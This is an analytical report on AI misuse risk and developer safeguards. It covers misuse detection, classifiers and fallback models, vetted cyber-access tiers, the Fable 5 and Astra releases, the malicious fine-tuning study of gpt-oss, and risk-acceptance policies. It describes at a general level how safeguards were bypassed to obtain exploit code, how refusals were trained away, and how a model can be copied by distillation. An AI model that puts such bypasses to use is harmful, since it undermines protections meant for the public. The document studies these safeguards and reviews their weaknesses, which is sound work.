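The number of misuse cases a developer finds depends on how much misuse there is and how much of it the developer detects. A developer that finds 50 cases may have caught half of 100 or one in twenty of 1,000. If it finds 100 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have got better at detecting it. While the logging was off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the company would have found no cases there, however many there were.

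Published cases are an even smaller selection. Anthropic says that it chose the cases it published because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical. OpenAI and Google also publish reports on misuse of their models, but a reader can't compare companies by counting the cases in each report. The company with the most cases might have the most attackers, the best investigators or the longest report. No company can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

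The same problem affects reports of little misuse. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another on its answers, and it points to the models' safeguards as an explanation. The safeguards may be the reason, but these models are also newer than most in the report, so attackers have had less time with them. The people best able to get past the safeguards may also be the best at avoiding detection.

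Developers can roughly estimate how much misuse they miss by having a red team run mock attacks without warning the people who monitor the system. If the monitors catch 70 of 100 mock attacks, the detection rate for attacks of that kind is about 70%. Real attackers may behave differently, however, and the red team can only imitate methods it knows about.

Another approach compares two ways of finding misuse. Suppose a developer's classifiers find 60 malicious accounts in a year, and outside tips lead to 40, of which the classifiers had already found 12, or 30%. If the classifiers found the same share of all malicious accounts, there would be about 200 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the method works only if accounts the classifiers miss are as likely to show up in a tip as those they catch. Someone careful enough to fool the classifiers is probably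 harder for outsiders to spot too, so the true number is likely to be higher than 200.

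## How the assessment shapes the system

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model, or learns that people are already misusing the model, has to decide what to change. The threat model helps by describing what the attacker needs from the system. An amateur who wants laboratory advice needs answers, so the developer can make the model refuse to give them. A gang that wants to run a hundred attacks at once also needs accounts, tools and computing time, and the developer can limit those even if the gang gets past the refusals.

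### Matching measures to findings

| What the assessment found | Measure that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The model has dangerous knowledge that few people have | Filtering the training data |
| The model gives harmful help when asked | Refusal training, partial answers |
| Users can talk the model out of refusing | Classifiers, a switch to a weaker model |
| Attackers divide their work into harmless-looking requests | Account monitoring |
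| Honest professionals need the same help as attackers | Identity checks and separate access |
| The system can carry out steps of an attack itself | Limits on tools |
| A thief with the parameters could remove the other protections | Security for the model's weights |

Only the first measure tries to stop the model from gaining the ability. The developer removes hazardous documents before training, which is difficult because ordinary biology contains much of the same information. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025, and also roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving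 the data seems to have made little difference, perhaps because the important facts appear in many documents.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Instead of refusing outright, the model can give a partial answer. If someone asks how hackers broke into a water company, it can say that they used a stolen password and explain how the company could have stopped them, without writing any attack code. Partial answers suit dual-use questions because an honest user often needs only the general part, but an attacker may be able to piece together a complete answer from several partial ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at answering unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones.

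Classifiers add a second check, so a user who gets past the model also has to get past a separate program. The developer chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Because of this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the classifier usually gets help with something harmless, and would need a much larger gap to reach the dangerous material.

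When a classifier blocks a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Honest users still get an answer, so false alarms do less harm and the developer can block a wider range of requests. Attackers are limited to what the weaker model can do, so the developer has to assess that model too.

Monitoring is meant to catch attackers who spread a project over many requests. OpenAI looks across conversations for signs of cyber misuse by high-risk users, and it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from flagged accounts. This helps when different people send identical requests.

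A developer that checks customers' identities can give some of them more help than the public gets. These checks are of little use if someone steals a verified customer's account, so since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual members of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, to use hardware security keys. Members also sign legal statements about how they will use the models.

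Limiting an AI system's tools leaves some of the work to the user, who may not be able to do it. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, and to keep agents off the open internet. These precautions mainly restrain an agent that exceeds its instructions. A malicious customer would choose the looser setting, so the developer has to enforce the limits itself to guard against misuse.

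Safeguards outside the model stop working if someone steals its weights, the parameters that make up the model. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and isolates the systems that hold them.

### One model released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security teams and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it would not release models of this class to everyone until it had better safeguards. A public version followed in less than three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

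On 9 June, Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names, and announced a third kind of access for biologists.

| Version | Who could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Classifiers for cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and copying of the model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| Biology access (planned) | A small number of life scientists | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, cyber safeguards kept |

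When one of Fable 5's classifiers detected a request in the area it covered, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system told the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The assessment showed that the model could do much more of a cyberattack than find and exploit flaws. It could also gather information about a target and move between machines inside a network. A classifier that looked only for exploit code would have missed those stages, so Anthropic made its classifiers cover offensive hacking more broadly. Because defenders need many of the same skills, Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a version of the model without these classifiers.

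The second finding concerned biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and partly because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that scientists use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic's models, without any training for the task, beat specialised protein models.

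This is modest evidence for such a wide restriction. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and someone designing a dangerous virus would have to get many other traits right. But the company wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and had no classifier that could separate the dangerous questions from the rest, so it sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8.

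The copying classifier addresses a different route to misuse. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The copy might then be available without any safeguards.

Anthropic also placed a hidden limit on Fable 5. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the company's explanation that Fable 5 would become less effective at some work on building AI models, without users being notified. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The next day, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the policy after researchers accused it of secret sabotage. One advantage of a hidden limit over a visible refusal is that an attacker doesn't learn which phrasing failed. But an honest user can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the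 model's best attempt, and may rely on it.

### The June suspension and later changes

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it could not block only foreign nationals and suspended both versions for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. By that account, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also causes more false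 alarms in routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Since then, Anthropic has mostly loosened the safeguards. In August 2026, it changed the classifiers so that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions. In September, it let the updated Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this and other changes cut false alarms in cybersecurity by 60%. The Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws in June. The reversal makes sense if the June block was a safety margin, but programmers put up with the extra refusals for about two months to prevent something Anthropic later decided to allow.

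### Astra for the public and for vetted defenders

OpenAI made a similar split in September 2026, after rating Astra Critical for cyberattack. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would review code for security problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, that version refused more advanced work, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real.

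At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to members of Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers in its programme for defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the tiers worked in August with earlier models. Blue members used GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cyber requests. Members of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further to do advanced security work and refuse fewer requests for it.

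OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests because the model's own refusal training still blocked them. OpenAI had to train a different model to give experts this help. In one of OpenAI's examples, the request is for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac. A security tester might need it to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use it to steal passwords. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request. The test doesn't measure what Blue members gain on ordinary defensive tasks, where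 the classifiers may have been the main obstacle.

The two companies' designs would fail differently if someone stole the weights. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. If those safeguards are mostly separate classifiers, a thief who took Fable 5's weights would immediately have something close to Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse advanced requests after a theft, so the thief would have to retrain it, though the gpt-oss study showed that retraining is not much of an obstacle for someone with the right skills.

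In November 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised version of Astra, to some Daybreak Red customers. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. This training reduces the risk of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it doesn't help if a customer lies about which targets are theirs, so vetting customers still matters.

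### Publishing the weights

Every measure in these two releases can change after launch. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in a day and rewrote its classifiers within weeks. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this ability, because people keep the copies they download. The developer also can't ban users or see what they do with the model. Filtering the training data still has some effect, and refusal training lasts until someone removes it.

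A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later if the model turns out to be harmless. But it can't take back published weights if someone later discovers how to make the model far more dangerous. An assessment before publication therefore has to cover what people could turn the model into, as well as what it does at release.

OpenAI tried to assess the misuse risk of gpt-oss by acting as the attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

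The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal sets of biology questions. Because they noticed that the model was especially weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained the model to spot them. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

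They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level, and those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

- **Biology:** the training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests one of the others already came close to the version OpenAI planned to publish.
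- **Cyberattack:** the training barely helped. The model did worse than o3 on every test and, like o3, completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on good ideas too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little biological risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either area. OpenAI then published the weights.

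### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

The study by Wallace and colleagues supports two claims, and its errors affect them differently. The claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available is fairly well supported. The researchers gave dangerous training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

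The claim that gpt-oss couldn't reach the High level is weaker. The researchers had little training data and simple tools, and their hacking puzzles included no unknown flaws in real software. They also note that an attacker might gain more by adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, pointed out that o3 was already close to OpenAI's High level and beat the expert scores on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but didn't reveal them, so outsiders can't tell how close the results came to them. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR did not examine whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or consider better-funded groups, such as a biology company that heavily retrains the model for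 legitimate reasons and then publishes its own version.

A similar study of a leading open-weight model from late 2026 would probably reach a different conclusion about cyberattack. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it considered every model it had tested to be well below High in cyberattack capability. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattack. If that gap holds, the best open-weight models would have reached High between June and September 2026, even without additional training for attack.

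Training a model in dangerous skills may also achieve more now. It did little for gpt-oss because the model was bad at long tasks in general, and newer models are much better at those. OpenAI's training made Astra better at hacking, so extra training can evidently help a model that already has strong general skills.

Biology is harder to judge because the lag there could differ. But gpt-oss was close to o3, and o3 was close to the threshold, so an open-weight model would need only a small improvement on gpt-oss to cross it. A developer would therefore have to repeat the study rather than rely on the 2025 result.

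The other claim might still hold, since each new open-weight model can add little risk beyond that of the models already available. These small increases add up, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider total risk as well as added risk. They suggest research into models that resist harmful retraining, and wider protection for society against the attacks themselves.

### What the safeguards cost

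The most visible drawback is that some honest people don't get help. Suppose users send a million security requests, of which 100 are harmful. A narrow classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A wider one blocks 99 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. The wider classifier stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, over 4,000 for each. That could be a good trade if one harmful request might lead to an epidemic, but a terrible one if it might lead to a defaced website.

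Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the effect varied between users. A biologist who asked Fable 5 about her work in June would have got the weaker model most of the time, while a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. Security workers complained about several companies' models too, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high rates of refusal. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could also interrupt work unrelated to security, especially long tasks. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when a customer's own software calls the model, the task just stops.

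Safeguards also take computing power and staff. OpenAI uses tools to check all of Astra's outside work for signs that the model is exceeding its orders, and says this has a "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Customers lose some privacy because a developer can only find an attack spread over many requests if it keeps those requests. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began storing traffic from all business customers for 30 days, including those who reached the models through another company's cloud service. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. Even with these limits, the storage is a serious loss of privacy for a law firm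 or hospital that had chosen a service that stored nothing.

Anthropic later announced a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls, which it says is as private as keeping no data. It planned to phase this in from the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, it allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 with no stored data, which reduces its ability to detect slow attacks that those customers split into parts. The added risk therefore depends largely on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

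Access is also unequal. OpenAI lets 16 approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, use its cyber models on behalf of clients. The clients receive the results but never the models (Help Net Security, *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, 2026). A small company may be better off this way, since it probably has nobody who could use the model well. But it has to pay a partner, and it can't check areas the partner had no time for. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 first for a set of American organisations, so its foreign partners waited for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

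*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits for its models. Credits help a water company that lacks money only if it can get approval.

### How widely to share dangerous abilities

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about how widely to share their models. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) described OpenAI opening its cyber models to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to town offices, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview within a small consortium. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that help with defence should not go only to "the biggest fanciest companies" and that OpenAI should not be the only one to decide who gets it. Anthropic argued that a slower approach was needed to hold back an arms race with hackers.

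The main argument for broad access is that attackers will get these abilities anyway as open-weight models improve. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Most software also belongs to organisations that no consortium would invite, such as town councils, and nobody else will look for flaws in a council's own payment system.

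There is evidence that defenders make good use of access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's cyber response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. In a European review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95%. Although OpenAI chose these cases to promote its programme, the fixes are real. The cases support giving access to vetted experts, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if everyone had it.

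The case for restriction rests on the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. An attacker can use a flaw the day the model finds it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers are ahead until the fix is installed.

Each new member also adds another way for attackers to get in. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, through a stolen account or a dishonest employee. If these breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1% with 12 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. As a programme grows, it has to rely more on monitoring because it can no longer expect every member to stay secure.

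Vetted access tries to combine the benefits of releasing a model and withholding it. Suppose a new model can find a certain security flaw today, attackers will have an open-weight model that can find it in six months, and the fix takes two months to write and install. If only defenders have the new model, they can install the fix four months before attackers can find the flaw. If everyone has it or nobody does, defenders and attackers find the flaw at the same time, either now or in six months, and attackers have two months to exploit it before the fix is installed.

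The defenders' head start is useful only if they use it to fix flaws. It doesn't help if no approved organisation examines the flawed software, or if a company takes a year to install updates. This is a good reason to approve many organisations quickly, including ones outside the largest firms, but a weaker reason to lift the limits for the public, since most chatbot users don't maintain software.

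In practice, the companies have moved towards this middle position. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's advanced abilities to testers, and Anthropic began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many people to approve and how much the public version should refuse.

A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, so someone who learns how a virus could become more dangerous may have no quick way to protect anyone. Biologists can still use AI to develop treatments and detect outbreaks, so refusing to help them would also lead to deaths. This justifies giving access to researchers the developer can check, but everyone else should face tighter limits than in cybersecurity.

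## Deciding how much risk to accept, and who checks

Two people can agree that releasing a model would add five expected deaths a year and still disagree about whether to release it, because deciding whether those deaths are acceptable, for what benefit and at whose risk, is a matter of values rather than evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe how standard risk management separates this decision from the estimate. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. Analysts then estimate the likelihood and the consequences before anyone compares the estimate with the criteria. The order matters because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the estimate can set the limit just above it.

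### Three rules for one estimate

Suppose a certain kind of attack would cause 100 expected deaths a year without AI, and other companies' systems have already raised that figure to 160. A developer estimates that its model, with safeguards, would raise it to 165 but would also save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research.

| Rule | Limit | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on total risk | 120 expected deaths a year from this attack | 165 | Fails |
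| Limit on added risk | 10 more expected deaths a year | 5 more | Passes |
| Weighing risk against benefit | More lives saved than lost | 50 saved, 5 lost | Passes |

If the model saved only three lives a year, it would meet the limit on added risk but fail the comparison of lives saved with deaths added. The results would be reversed if it added 40 deaths and saved 200 lives.

A limit on total risk is closest to what the public cares about, but one company can't meet it alone. The total in the example was over the limit before the developer did anything, so the limit would block even a model that added no risk. A company can on its own apply a limit on added risk, but it could then keep releasing models while the total climbed.

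Weighing benefits against risks is the only one of these rules that accounts for what people lose when a company holds a model back. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with large enough benefits could pass at almost any level of risk. The developer also usually estimates the benefits, and the risks may fall on people who don't share in them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies mainly on weighing risks against benefits. Each Risk Report must estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

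### The argument from rivals' models

Developers can also defend a release by pointing to what attackers can already get:

1. Other systems already offer this ability.
2. So this release adds little risk.
3. Only added risk should count.
4. So the release is acceptable.

OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss relied partly on this reasoning, as did Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' bypass.

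A developer can test whether other systems offer the ability, but it has to test systems that the attacker in the threat model could use. A rival's model doesn't count if only vetted security firms can log in, or if its safeguards would take the attacker months to defeat.

A new system can add risk even when an equivalent one exists. It may be cheaper or easier to use, and attackers can switch to it if they lose access to the other system's help. For example, if the only other system that offers the help has its safeguards fixed by its developer next month, attackers will still be able to get that help from the new one. The new system's developer therefore has to estimate the added risk over the whole time its model will be available, which is indefinite if the weights are published.

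The claim that only added risk should count is the most doubtful. Twelve releases that each add five deaths would all pass a limit of ten but together add 60, which is how the total in the example could have risen from 100 to 160. The rule works even less well when systems are interchangeable. If six systems would each give attackers the same help, withdrawing any one of them changes nothing, so each company can truthfully say that its system adds no risk, even though withdrawing all six might prevent 60 deaths a year.

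A company can reply that it controls only its own models. If the developer in the example withholds its model, expected deaths fall only from 165 to 160, and the public loses the 50 lives that the model would have saved. This is a good argument against making a single company enforce a limit on the total, but it doesn't work against a regulator, who can act on all the companies at once.

A company's decision can also affect what its rivals do, although the reply assumes otherwise. Every release makes it easier for the next company to say that the ability is already available. If holding a model back led even one rival to hold back a similar one, the decision would reduce risk by more than the company's own model would have added.

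A developer that discounts the risks of its model because rivals' models can do the same things also has to discount the model's benefits. With those rival models available, most of the 50 lives would be saved without this release.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Some safety policies, including OpenAI's and the 2025 version of Anthropic's, let the company relax its requirements if a competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such clauses tie a company's standards to what the industry does instead of to the absolute level of risk. If each company may relax when another does, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

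Anthropic made a stronger promise in its original 2023 policy. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

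The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. It now promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including biological weapons classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It also lists stronger protections that it thinks the whole industry needs, but won't commit to adopting them alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. That gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
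- **Governments had moved slowly** and were putting competitiveness and economic growth first.
- **One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The company could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

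These reasons rest on a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

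A promise that lapses when competitors are ahead protects the public least when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that people would be upset about the loss of a hard commitment. It said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. That is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it also means the pledge never bound the company as tightly as many readers thought.

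Others object to the strategy behind the policy, which is to stay at the frontier and show rivals that responsible practices are possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that this also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that the benefit doesn't justify this because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

The collective action argument is weaker for misuse because it applies mainly to pausing development, while most misuse depends on access to a finished model. A company can withhold a model from the public and continue its research, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The company gives up revenue but keeps what it has learned. If no rival will have the same ability for six months, withholding the model prevents six months of added harm, even if it makes no difference after that.

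### What the new policy promises about rivals

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
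| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To delay until it at least matches their protections |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Nothing in the table requires a delay when Anthropic and a careless competitor are level, which is the situation that most worries people who fear a race. "Highly capable" also covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or that dramatically accelerate AI progress, so a model that could help design a new biological weapon but fell short of that level would not trigger either promise to delay.

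The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument from rivals' models. If the company thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The Trust is a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

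Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026. In November it postponed the main training run for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the run will start in January 2027, at least six weeks late, so that the company can better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if those improvements aren't good enough by then. OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September.

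These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence about the old pledge, which could have required a stop with no end date. Both companies also paused voluntarily, so an outsider who thought either should have paused earlier or for longer had no promise to hold it to.

### When the developer is the judge

In most cases the company that hopes to sell a model also chooses the threat models, designs the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the result is acceptable. Caution costs the company money. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. Delay also gives competitors time to catch up.

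This can distort the result even when everyone is honest. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five uncertain numbers, and for each one the assessors choose a defensible value that is too low by a factor of 1.5. The final estimate will be too low by a factor of about 7.6, even though each choice would look reasonable to a reviewer.

Anthropic has judged its own lapses in safety testing. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a review from October 2024, when its policy required tests every three months. The latest round had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, and those in one area had not been designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. It had sensible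 reasons, since the shorter interval encouraged rushed testing, and outsiders know about the lapses only because it published them. But the company was judging its own breach of rules that it had written and could relax.

Self-assessment doesn't always favour the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The ratings have no numbers attached, so a reader can't tell how much risk "low" allows.

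An outside reviewer can correct for bias only if the company must allow the review. Anthropic requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Both conditions must hold, so a severe risk of biological misuse would not be enough by itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, and Anthropic can invite one.

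The rules for reviewers are fairly strict. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and they may publish their disagreements. However, they receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their verdict could arrive after the decision. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

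### How twelve companies' policies scored

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues all worked at SaferAI, the non-profit behind the nine models of cyberattack. In December 2025, they graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge. They gave these four areas equal weight.

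They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria describe an ideal, so a young industry was likely to score low. But a company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying commitments that competitors have already made.

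Stelling and colleagues found that the companies said almost nothing about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company had a limit that combined probability with severity, and none described a process for setting one. The companies also did not state any measurable standard for their safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

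Only Anthropic mentioned outside validation of threat models. It expected its security audits to validate the threat models for risks such as theft of the model weights, but made no such provision for its main risk areas, such as biological weapons. Later checks can't make up for this gap, because developers design them around the threat model.

The study graded only companies' written policies, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly and a company that broke its detailed promises would score well. The researchers mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although xAI had promised in its policy to share test results. A company could also earn credit for a threshold far too high to be useful.

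The rankings depend on these choices. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the study, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the company's score doesn't reflect the withdrawal of the pause pledge or the new rules on external review.

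### What outsiders can compel

The British and American government institutes test models with the developers' cooperation. Their results can embarrass a company or persuade it to strengthen a safeguard, but the company decides how to respond. The US government did force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, but it used export controls, which were designed to restrict foreign access, not to assess a model's safety.

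California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public release. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to replace specific commitments, such as testing every model within 30 days, with vague ones, such as testing "as appropriate", because violations of vague commitments probably can't be proven.

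Illinois also has an audit law. An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its records match its public claims, which should make false statements riskier. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own policy can't correct a threshold that is too high.

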